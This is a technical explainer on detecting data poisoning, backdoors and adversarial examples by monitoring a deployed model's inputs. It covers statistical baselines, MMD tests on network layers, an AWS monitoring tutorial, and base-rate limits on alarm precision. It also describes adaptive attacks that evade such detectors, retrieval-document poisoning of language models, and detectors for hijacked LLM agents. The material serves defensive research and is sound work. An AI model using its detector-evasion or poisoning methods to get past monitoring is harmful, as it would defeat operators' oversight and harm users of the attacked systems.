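# Detecting data poisoning and adversarial inputs by monitoring what a deployed model receives

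## What an input baseline is and which attacks it could reveal

An input baseline, or input profile, is a stored statistical description of normal data for a deployed machine-learning model. Input monitoring compares the data the model receives with this baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. This helps operators notice when ordinary events, such as a sensor failing or a shop starting to sell in a new country, make the incoming data unlike the model's training data. The same comparison might also expose people who deliberately tamper with inputs, and security guidance now recommends it for that purpose.

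An operator can monitor inputs as soon as requests arrive, without knowing the correct answers. Measuring accuracy requires those answers, which are often late, expensive or missing after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US standards agency NIST that draws on three workshops from 2025 and 87 papers, lists this problem among the barriers to monitoring.

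### Building the baseline

The operator of a model that scores card payments for fraud starts with a reference set, which is a sample of trusted inputs. This might be, for example, 100,000 payments from a month that investigators have already checked. If the sample contains hostile payments, they will be included in the baseline as normal, and this error will affect every later comparison.

Next the operator summarises the sample. The crudest summary is a range for each feature (payments run from 0.50 to 9,000 euros). A histogram, which counts how many values fall into each interval, holds more: it would register a sudden crowd of payments at 999 euros, all of them well inside the range. But ranges and histograms usually treat one feature at a time. A payment of 3,000 euros may be common, and so may a payment at a parking meter, while a payment of 3,000 euros at a parking meter is not. To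 catch the combination, the operator needs a distance that takes all the features together. For tables of numbers a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the new input, μ holds the average of each feature in the reference set, and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much the features vary and how they vary together. An input scores high when it lies away from the average in a direction in which normal inputs hardly vary.

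Distances between raw values work badly for images and text. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its values but not what it shows. Operators therefore often compare representations, the numbers a network computes for an input in an inner layer. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists suitable measures for each type of data in *Input threats*, a chapter of its online guide, the AI Exchange. For text, it recommends distances between embeddings, which are representations of words or whole sentences. For images, it suggests, among others, a structural similarity index, which compares patches of two pictures.

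The operator then sets the alarm threshold by scoring a second sample of normal inputs, not used in the summary, and picking the value that only a tolerable share of them exceeds. A threshold at the 95th percentile gives a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of normal inputs will raise an alarm. This rate holds only while normal traffic stays the same. OWASP similarly advises testing the detector on normal use and setting the threshold where the false-positive rate is still acceptable.

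This procedure does not control the detection rate, the share of attacks that the monitor flags, because the operator has not seen the attacks. An operator can instead set the threshold to reach a chosen detection rate, as Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) did in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They studied agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as mail or a web browser, and trained detectors on records of normal and hijacked sessions. Their main threshold flags 80% of the attacks in the training data, regardless of how many false alarms result. This approach requires labelled attacks and assumes that future attacks will resemble them.

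### One input, a batch, or one user's series

So far the monitor has compared one input at a time with the baseline. Only this approach makes it easy to block an input before the model acts on it, but a single input provides little evidence.

A monitor can also pool all the inputs from an hour or a day and compare the batch with the reference set, for instance with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Pooling reveals shifts too small to notice in any single input. If a camera lens is getting dirty and every photograph is slightly darker, no single photograph looks odd, but the day's average brightness drops. However, pooling can hide a small number of hostile inputs, since ten among 10,000 make up only 0.1% of the batch and will hardly change a histogram. A batch alarm also usually comes after the model has answered, without identifying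 which input caused it.

Some attacks show only in the sequence of inputs from one user. OWASP describes two such patterns. A run of inputs that differ only slightly, often with rising confidence scores from the model, may come from somebody searching for an input that fools it. Inputs that cover the whole range of possibilities very evenly may come from somebody copying the model through its answers. OWASP advises comparing inputs across a long window, because an attacker can slip unrelated requests between the probing ones. Both patterns can be detected only if the monitor knows which inputs come from the same person, and an attacker with fifty accounts can spread one series across all of them. An honest tester who tries systematic variations will also look like an attacker.

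OWASP lists these tasks as separate controls. "Anomalous input handling" looks for unusual inputs without using knowledge of what attacks look like. "Evasion input handling" checks individual inputs for signs of known types of manipulation, and "unwanted input series handling" covers sequences of inputs. A broader control, "monitor use", collects the logs and alarms from the other controls and links them to a response.

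### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences, traces early instances to spam filters in 2004. According to the catalogue, two research groups independently found in 2013 how to produce such inputs by following the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input value.

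Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make. If x is the original image and δ the change, the attacker submits x + δ and must keep the size of δ at or below ε. Size needs a definition, called a norm, and two are common:

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker may change every input value, but none by more than ε. L2 measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, so an L2 limit lets the attacker change a few values by a large amount if the rest stay nearly the same.

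A distance threshold loose enough to accept new photographs will generally also accept one altered by an adversarial attack. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An L-infinity limit of 8/255, about 0.03, lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by the full amount moves the image an L2 distance of 0.03137 × √150,528, or about 12.2. Two unrelated photographs whose values differ by 0.25 on average are at least 97 apart, so the attack moves the image roughly an eighth of that distance. Range checks also miss the attack if the attacker keeps every value between 0 and 1. If half the changes go up and half go down by the same amount, the average brightness doesn't change either.

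OWASP concludes that looking for anomalous input is often ineffective against such attacks because attackers design them to resemble normal input. It makes a partial exception for adversarial patches, which are small visible stickers that an attacker can place in a real scene. A defender has a better chance of detecting an attack in the model's internal representations than in the pixels, because an attack that changes the model's output must also change the values in at least one inner layer. Only tests can show whether that change stands out from the layer's normal variation.

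Detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike the model's training data, may not catch every adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues point out that adversarial examples may just as well come from the same distribution as the training data. They also cite an impossibility result by Fang and colleagues on detecting out-of-distribution inputs when their distribution overlaps with that of the training data.

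### Poisoning, backdoors and drift on a timeline

Unlike adversarial examples, data poisoning involves tampering with the training data. The attacker plants data that a model will learn from, so that it later misbehaves. A backdoor is a special case in which the planted examples carry a wrong label and a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The trained model behaves well until the trigger appears in an input. Drift is a change in the distribution of inputs over time, whether or not an attacker causes it.

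| | During data collection and training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The attacker changes nothing | An altered input arrives |
| Poisoning to lower general accuracy | The attacker plants harmful data | Ordinary inputs arrive, and more of the answers are wrong |
| Poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs | The attacker plants data that change the answers for those inputs | The chosen inputs arrive unaltered |
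| Backdoor | The attacker plants examples with the trigger | Ordinary inputs arrive until someone submits the trigger |
| Drift | Nothing hostile need happen | The mix of inputs changes |

In the second and third rows, the deployed model receives nothing unusual, so an input baseline cannot reveal the attack. Performance figures may show a fall in general accuracy, but they probably won't show wrong answers to a few chosen inputs. Input monitoring is more promising against backdoors because the attacker also has to act after the model is deployed. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time.

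A monitor could detect poisoning in three ways, most obviously by spotting the trigger in a live input. A useful trigger must be rare in normal operation, because otherwise the owners would notice the model misbehaving, and a baseline measures how rare an input is. But a monitor can miss a pattern that is rare at one company's entrance gate if that pattern appears in its reference data. Vassilev and colleagues mention a poisoned face recognition system whose triggers were physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings, and most large reference sets of faces will include some of both.

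Poison can also arrive as live data that the operator later uses for retraining. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that monitor industrial plants for attacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent readings because pumps and sensors age. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the detector to accept them, and the detector then misses the real attack. A check on incoming data would have to catch the false readings before they enter the next reference set, at a time when the operator expects readings to change.

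The remaining route for an attack is through documents that a model retrieves. Many language models search a stored collection to help answer questions, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers. In an attack called Phantom, which Vassilev and colleagues cite, a single crafted document was enough to serve several hostile aims. This is also called poisoning, although it doesn't change the model's weights as poisoning usually does. The harmful text enters the model's input alongside an innocent question, so a monitor that reads only what users type will miss it. OWASP therefore recommends logging which pieces of text each request retrieved, and who added each document to the collection and when. Investigators can then trace a bad answer to its source.

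Inputs can also drift for innocent reasons, which complicates all three cases. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in a model's output. The distinction is sound, but a baseline can't make it, because it measures how far inputs have moved and not why. OWASP gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters a newly released car model, which is a harmless input worth learning from.

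### What the attacker knows

Even an attacker with no access to the target model can train a substitute, craft adversarial examples against it, and then submit them to the target. This often works because inputs that fool one model often fool another. According to OWASP, crafting the examples requires no queries to the target, so a monitor that looks for suspicious series of queries would not detect this preparation.

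An attacker with query access can send inputs, read the answers and use them to improve the next attempt, relying on either the model's confidence scores or just its final label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. OWASP puts the number in the thousands for an attacker who knows nothing about the model, and at about a tenth of that for one who knows everything about it. It also calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries would take about a week if queries were limited to one per minute. This would give a series monitor time to detect the attack and many queries to analyze.

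An attacker with full knowledge, including the model's parameters, can run the whole search on a private machine and send only the finished input. Researchers call this a white-box attack, an attack with little or no knowledge a black-box attack, and anything in between a gray-box attack. If a detector guards the model, full knowledge includes knowledge of the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge to get past the detector. In the simplest version, the attacker looks for a δ within the budget that produces the wrong output and also keeps the detector's score below the threshold. The relevant measure is then the bypass rate, the share of successful attacks that the detector accepts as normal. Vassilev and colleagues write that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and they want every new defence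 tested against adaptive attacks.

Real attackers sometimes use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by mathematical optimisation. This is somewhat encouraging for simple monitors, but the sample included only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any cleverer pages that the detector passed with confidence.

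### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The monitor flags 90 of the attacks and 49,995 of the 999,900 normal inputs, so only 0.18% of its 50,085 alarms are real. Detecting all 100 attacks would raise that share to only 0.2%.

The share of alarms that are real is the precision. If π is the share of hostile inputs, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

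precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When attacks are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-positive rate F. For half the alarms to be real in this example, F would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine false alarms per 100,000 normal inputs.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, the search for break-ins on computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions at one in a thousand. Even a rate of one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms a day in the example above, and only one alarm in twelve would be real.

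People who know the argument can still underestimate it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a system for spotting malicious commands on computers. It raised far more false alarms than its builders had expected, and they later traced the excess to the rarity of real attacks. They still advised against tightening the system much further, because a missed attack does more harm than wasting an analyst's time. That choice is defensible when a team of analysts has a few hundred alarms to review, but at 50,000 alarms a day nobody would read them.

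In a recent study by Abbasi and colleagues, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen hijacked session scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Changing only the proportion of innocent sessions that resembled attacks moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117. These detectors are not input baselines, because they learned from labelled attacks and read finished records of tool calls. But the attack rate affects precision in the same way, and 2% is two hundred times the rate in the example above. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, so the precision measured in such a test says very little about a deployed monitor. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer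 Security* (2020) warns of the same problem and recommends discussing false positives in relation to the base rate so that readers can judge the workload.

If the monitor pools inputs into batches of 1,000, it makes 1,000 decisions a day instead of a million, and a 5% false-positive rate means about 50 false alarms. But if the 100 hostile inputs are spread over the day, roughly one batch in ten contains a single hostile input, which the monitor has to detect among 999 normal ones.

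A better threshold will not remove all the false alarms either, because many of the inputs behind them really are unusual. OWASP notes that "Not all anomalous input is malicious, and not all malicious input is anomalous." A customer who buys a piano with a card normally used for groceries is doing something unusual but harmless. The photograph with its values changed by eight brightness steps is an attack that looks ordinary, and lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would also flag many harmless inputs.

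### Who asks for input monitoring

OWASP's guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act legally requires some form of detection for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(5), as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a method or mention baselines. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15(4) also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This is relevant to retraining with live data, though the wording concerns bias rather than attackers.

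None of this applies yet. A 2026 amending regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

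Operators who want to prepare have few settled numbers to work from. Rao and colleagues (March 2026) list "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as an open gap. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. They were discussing system performance rather than inputs, but an operator with an input baseline must also decide how much departure is too much. Participants also said that standards for monitoring after deployment were lacking, and one found it unclear what the plan was after an anomaly was detected. OWASP recommends that operators write that plan for each detector in advance, noting which alarms block an input automatically and which go to a person.

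## A cloud drift monitor tested on imperceptible image changes

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells SageMaker Model Monitor, which compares a deployed model's live inputs with a baseline at regular intervals. Customers normally use it to look for ordinary drift. AWS's tutorial *Detect adversarial inputs using Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor and Amazon SageMaker Debugger* includes code that adapts it to look for adversarial examples. The tutorial attacks ResNet18, an image classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small colour photographs in 200 classes. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels in the direction that increases the model's error, keeping the total change within the perturbation budget ε.

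In the tutorial's example, the model recognises a photograph of a goose but labels three altered copies as a mantis. When AWS compared a set of normal images with altered ones, it limited each pixel's change to an ε of 0.003 but did not state the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest change is about 0.77 (0.003 × 255) of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. If AWS had first divided the values by their standard deviation, another common practice, the change would be even smaller. Ordinary files store only whole steps, so an attacker could make changes this small only by sending decimal values straight to the model.

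### Why feature-by-feature statistics miss the attack

Many drift monitors check each feature separately. One popular measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share of reference values in each bin, pᵢ, with the share of live values, qᵢ:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means that the feature is stable and one above 0.25 means that it has changed a lot. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves,

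D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_live(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of values at or below x.

Suppose one pixel's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across images, and an attacker brightens all of them by 0.003. With ten equal bins, each inner bin loses 3% of its contents to the bin above and gains the same amount from the bin below. Only the end bins change, from 10% of the values to 9.7% and 10.3%. The PSI is then about 0.0002, far below the usual alarm level. The KS gap is 0.003. With two samples of 100 images, the gap must be about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, and the operator would need roughly 410,000 images in each sample for a gap of 0.003 to be significant. A real attack is even harder to detect, because PGD brightens a given pixel in some images and darkens it in others, so the shifts partly cancel.

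The large number of features makes each test even less sensitive. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 614 false alarms per batch. The operator therefore has to use a stricter level for each feature, such as 0.05/12,288.

### Comparing whole samples

AWS instead used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions using all features together. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel,

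k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The squared MMD between the reference distribution P and the live distribution Q is

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the similarity between the groups. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and cancel out. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only in that case.

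The operator has only samples, and chance differences between them give a nonzero estimate even when nothing is wrong. A permutation test measures how large such chance differences tend to be. The operator computes the squared MMD between, say, 100 reference and 100 live inputs, then pools all 200, shuffles them, deals them into two new groups of 100 and computes it again. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, a study of detectors of this kind, give the resulting p-value as

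p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as the original) / (R + 1),

where R is the number of shuffles. If 19 of 999 shuffled values reach the original one, p is 0.02. When both samples come from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "live" are arbitrary, so the original value is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. An alarm whenever p is at or below 0.05 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

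AWS's tutorial reverses this rule by treating a p-value greater than the threshold as evidence that the distributions differ. A small p-value is evidence of a difference. The tutorial then says that raising the threshold from 5% to 10% catches more attacks and causes more false alarms, which is true only under the correct rule.

### From raw inputs to inner layers

Detecting adversarial examples this way goes back to Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the model would classify them correctly. A consistent statistical test should then find the difference, given enough examples. But to evade the test, an attacker only needs to keep the difference too small to detect with the number of examples the operator has.

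They ran an MMD test directly on the input values of three datasets: handwritten digits, Android app features, and medical measurements. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 repetitions of the test raised an alarm. Fifty adversarial inputs were often enough to meet this standard, and ten were enough for one attack. But 500 were too few when an attack on a decision tree changed one pixel per digit on average.

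Many of the detected changes were large. One of the digit attacks had an ε of 0.275, which is about 70 brightness steps and some 90 times AWS's figure. Harmless changes also changed the distance. Blurring the digits raised the MMD from 0.105 to 1.021, while the strongest attack in the same comparison reached 0.603, so an operator who saw only the distance would have been more concerned about the blur than the attack.

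Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that the test needs a large enough batch and cannot identify which inputs someone has altered. To find individual attacks, they trained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. They noted that newer optimisation-based attacks had already defeated their approach.

The test on raw inputs then failed on small colour photographs. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed the failure for six kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a set of such photographs in ten classes. They attributed it to the test's Gaussian kernel, which gives equal weight to pixel differences everywhere in the image, including the many unrelated to what it shows. Their replacement kernel also compares representations from the classifier's second-to-last layer, and they tuned its bandwidths to make the test as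 sensitive as possible. With batches of 500 images, this version outperformed every other test they tried.

Gao and colleagues also found a problem with the permutation test, which assumes that inputs are independent. Several altered copies of one photograph are not independent, so the test can raise more false alarms than its threshold is meant to allow. They corrected for this with another resampling method, the wild bootstrap. Video causes the same problem even without an attacker, because successive frames are nearly identical.

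Users of off-the-shelf drift tools also have to choose between pixels and representations. Alibi Detect, an open-source Python library, offers feature-by-feature KS tests and an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel, and users decide whether to run them on raw inputs or the output of an inner layer. The MMD test on raw pixels is much the same test that failed on CIFAR-10.

### Detection rates by layer

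AWS ran the MMD test on several layers of ResNet18, 100 times per layer, each time with 100 normal and 100 adversarial images drawn at random. The detection rate is the share of those runs that raised an alarm at the 5% level.

| Layer | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 12 | 95% |
| 14 | 100% |
| 15 | 100% |

The alarm rates at layers 1 and 4 match those expected from a test that detects nothing, since about 5% of comparisons between two normal samples also raise an alarm. The same images were indistinguishable at the start of the network but easy to tell apart ten layers later.

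An early layer computes weighted sums over small patches of the image. A change of less than one brightness step alters those sums only slightly, much less than they vary between ordinary photographs. But PGD sets the direction of each pixel's change so that the small effects add up as they pass through the network. By the last layers, they must be large enough to change the model's prediction from goose to mantis. PGD is designed only to increase the model's error, not to make the image's representation resemble that of a real mantis. The representations of altered images therefore often lie where there are few from normal images of any class. Gao and colleagues likewise found a larger MMD in the last group of convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 than in the earlier groups.

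AWS concludes that the penultimate layer, the one before the final classification, is often sufficient, and recommends combining several layers against more sophisticated attacks. Combining layers is sound advice even for standard attacks. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) tested a larger network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a widely used package of several attacks. At an ε of 0.01, AutoAttack fooled the model 99% of the time. With 100 adversarial images per test, the detection rate was 100% at layers 8 and 11, 63% at layer 14, and only 10% at layer 17, the penultimate layer.

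### The hourly monitor

AWS's finished monitor records only the penultimate layer's output. A companion tool, SageMaker Debugger, saves this output at intervals while the model processes validation images during training, which creates the reference set. After deployment, Debugger saves the same output for every request. Once an hour, Model Monitor starts a job that runs the MMD test on the new records and publishes a detection rate, which the operator can plot over time.

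The job also uses the model's predictions. Kaya and colleagues, whose detectors work in a similar way, explain that a test ignoring predictions will raise a false alarm if the live inputs all happen to show geese while the reference set covers 200 classes. They avoid this by choosing reference images with the same mix of predicted classes as the live batch.

To help find the altered images, the job scores how much each input contributed to the alarm and lists the top 100. This partly addresses Grosse and colleagues' complaint that a batch test cannot identify individual attacks. But each job in AWS's test run processed only 200 to 300 requests, so the list covered a third to a half of them. AWS doesn't report what share of the listed images were adversarial.

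The test run lasted three hours. The detection rate was 100% between 5 and 6 p.m. and then fell. The two images with the highest scores were a jellyfish that the model had labelled an orange and a camel it had labelled a panda. AWS describes the perturbations as "very visible" in the background of both, so the live run apparently used a much larger ε than 0.003. The run shows that the recording, scheduling and scoring work together, but the evidence on imperceptible changes comes from the separate comparison of layers.

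The printed code also needs checking before anyone repeats the run, because it loads CIFAR-10 for the requests that are supposed to be normal, while the text describes a model trained on Tiny ImageNet. A monitor with a Tiny ImageNet baseline could correctly raise an alarm about those images even with no attacker involved.

### When only part of the traffic is hostile

In the comparison of layers, the adversarial sample contained no ordinary images. In live traffic, ordinary requests dilute the signal by an amount that can be calculated from the definition of the MMD. Let π again be the hostile share of the traffic, and A the distribution of adversarial images. The live distribution is then the mixture Q = (1 − π)P + πA.

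The MMD is the distance between two averages in the space that the kernel defines, and averages of mixtures mix in the same proportions. Writing μ for these averages,

μ_Q − μ_P = (1 − π)μ_P + πμ_A − μ_P = π(μ_A − μ_P),

and therefore

MMD²(P, Q) = π² MMD²(P, A).

If a tenth of the traffic is hostile, the squared MMD falls to a hundredth of its value when all the traffic is hostile. Chance differences in the squared MMD shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of each sample. To keep the attack detectable, n must therefore grow roughly as 1/π², where π is the hostile share of traffic. The table starts from AWS's 100 images per sample and assumes 250 requests an hour, about the rate in AWS's test run.

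| Hostile share | Squared MMD, relative to a wholly hostile sample | Live inputs needed | Hostile inputs among them | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100 | 100 | 24 minutes |
| 10% | 1/100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 40 hours |
| 1% | 1/10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 167 days |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. If 30 images were enough when every image was altered, the other two figures would be 3,000 and 300,000. Even then, the attacker in the bottom row would get thousands of altered images past the model before the test became reliable.

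The reference set has to grow as well. Zhou and colleagues express the precision of such tests as an effective sample size, nm/(n + m), for n reference inputs and m live ones. This number stays below n however large m becomes. Two samples of 100 have an effective size of 50, so a hostile share of 1% requires an effective size of 500,000 and at least that many trusted reference images, while Tiny ImageNet's test set has 10,000.

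Zhou and colleagues also tested detection when hostile images were mixed with clean ones. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using PGD with an ε of 8/255 and kept the reference set at 100 images. When 10% of the images were hostile, Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm for 4.4% of batches of 50 images and 5.6% of batches of 1,000, no better than its false-positive rate. The best of the other MMD tests, which combines several kernels, flagged 18.9% of the smaller batches and 57.8% of the larger ones. When 1% of the images were hostile, no MMD test flagged as many as 5% of batches at any batch size.

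Testing each class separately could partly solve this problem. Grosse and colleagues did so in their experiments and often needed fewer examples. An operator could group live inputs by the class the model predicts. Suppose 1% of traffic is hostile and the attacker wants every altered image to receive the same label, which normally goes to 1% of inputs. About half the images with that label are then hostile. By the rule above, the test needs about 400 images with that label, which takes roughly 20,000 requests instead of a million. This works only if the attacker concentrates on a few labels. With 200 classes, testing each at the 5% level would also produce about ten false alarms per round, so the operator would have to tighten the threshold.

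### An attack that minimises the distance

According to AWS's tutorial, a determined attacker who knows the model well can defeat tests on raw inputs, but inspecting the inner layers overcomes this. The 2022 paper by Kaya and colleagues reaches the opposite conclusion, although Kaya and three of its other authors also co-wrote the tutorial.

The paper introduces the statistical indistinguishability attack. The attacker knows the model's parameters, takes a set of ordinary images X₀, and looks for changes Δ that minimise

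γ Σᵢ MMDᵢ(X_g, X₀ + Δ) + Σⱼ L(ŷ(xⱼ + Δⱼ), Tⱼ).

MMDᵢ is the distance at layer i between the altered images and a guide set X_g of normal images. The second sum is small when the model gives each altered image the label Tⱼ that the attacker wants. The weight γ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. The method alters 250 images together so that the group has the spread of a normal sample.

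Kaya and colleagues first applied the attack to the penultimate layer alone. Gao and colleagues' test, which examines that layer, then flagged only 1% of 100-image batches. Tests on most earlier layers still flagged 80% to 100% of the batches, which supports AWS's advice to combine layers. But when the attack targeted all layers at once, tests at every layer of the ResNet-50 flagged only 0% to 3% of the batches, and 97% of the altered images still received the label the attacker wanted.

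Across three network designs and two datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, the detection rate at the best layer never exceeded 9% with 100, 200 or 300 images. Gao and colleagues' test did better in one case, reaching 28% with 300 images. Standard attacks were always detectable with fewer than 100 images.

Evading detection has drawbacks for the attacker. The main experiments used an ε of 0.03, which is nearly eight brightness steps and ten times the figure in AWS's layer comparison, though still a common limit in research. Altering 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took ten minutes on an ordinary graphics processor, compared with a minute and a half for PGD. Making γ very large reduced the detection rate of Gao and colleagues' test to 0.3% with 300 images, but only 58% of the altered images then fooled the model. The test also worked better with more data, detecting 78% of batches when it had 2,000 adversarial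 images, half of them for tuning the kernel, but a defender would have to receive many successful attacks to collect that many.

The attack was much weaker against a model whose parameters the attacker did not know. Kaya and colleagues prepared images on one network and sent them to another. Between 24% and 46% of the images fooled the second network, and a test on the best layer detected 84% to 99% of batches of 100. Testing several layers may therefore still be worthwhile for an operator who keeps the model secret, provided that hostile images make up most of a batch.

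Some researchers doubted that such a well-hidden attack was possible. Gao and colleagues had tried to evade their own test, and found that only 61% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and that the test still detected them. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, prove a result in the same spirit for classifiers with two classes:

error on adversarial inputs ≤ error on normal inputs + distance between the two distributions.

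An attack stops working if the attacker shrinks the distance in the theorem to zero, but that distance covers every possible difference between the two sets of inputs. Kaya and colleagues' attack only has to match the network's representations of them. An altered image of a goose can have the representation of a normal mantis image while its pixels still show a goose. The full distance between the inputs remains large, but a test on the network's own layers does not measure it.

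The attack also works against monitors designed to detect only non-malicious drift. One detector recognised a switch from photographs of the Boeing 737 to the Boeing 747 in 100% of tests, but after Kaya and colleagues altered the 747 images, the detection rate fell to 0%. They did the same with photographs to which they had added artificial snow. An attacker could use this to hide a real fault, so that the operator keeps trusting a model that is no longer suited to its inputs.

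### Measuring spread and instability instead

Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD is a poor distance measure for this task because it mainly responds to a shift in the average representation. Adversarial examples may be more or less spread out than normal images while their average hardly moves. They also tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a little random noise changes their representation a lot. The new test, USAD, compares the variance of the representations in the two samples. It also adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how the representation varies, and compares those patterns between the samples.

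In 1,000 repetitions with batches of ten adversarial images, generated using PGD with an ε of 4/255, USAD detected every batch. Gao and colleagues' test detected 29%. USAD also did better when adversarial images were mixed with clean ones. In the experiment described above, with a reference set of 100 and 10% of the images adversarial, it detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. For batches of 1,000, detection fell to 40% when 5% of the images were adversarial and to 7%, barely above the false-positive rate, when 1% were.

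USAD detected some adaptive attacks much better than others. When Zhou and colleagues modified PGD to reduce USAD's score, the test still detected 82% of batches of ten and almost all batches of 20. Against an adaptive version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, it detected only 45% of batches of 50. These results don't overturn those of Kaya and colleagues, who used about twice the budget of the modified PGD attack and targeted every layer.

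Zhou and colleagues also checked for false alarms under mild, harmless drift, using CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10. USAD's two components, run separately, raised alarms for 8% and 10% of the new batches instead of the intended 5%. When the researchers raised the thresholds so that only 1% of these batches triggered an alarm, both components still detected more than 99% of the PGD batches. An operator with examples of acceptable drift could set a threshold the same way. But in Kaya and colleagues' experiment, undisguised snow triggered an MMD test every time, so bad weather may still look like an attack.

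A flagged batch may contain both altered and ordinary images, so discarding it would waste the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues instead send flagged batches through a denoiser, a second network that they trained to remove adversarial changes, and then pass the result to the classifier. Batches that pass the test go straight to the classifier, so the denoiser does not reduce accuracy on them. This requires running the test before the classifier answers, whereas AWS's monitor runs once an hour, after the classifier has already labeled the images.

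## Ten detectors for single images and the attacks designed against them

Batch tests lose most of their power when only a few of the images are hostile. Detectors that score each image separately don't have this weakness, and researchers proposed many of them in 2016 and 2017, often with detection rates close to 100%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed attacks against ten detectors from seven recent papers and found that none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked.

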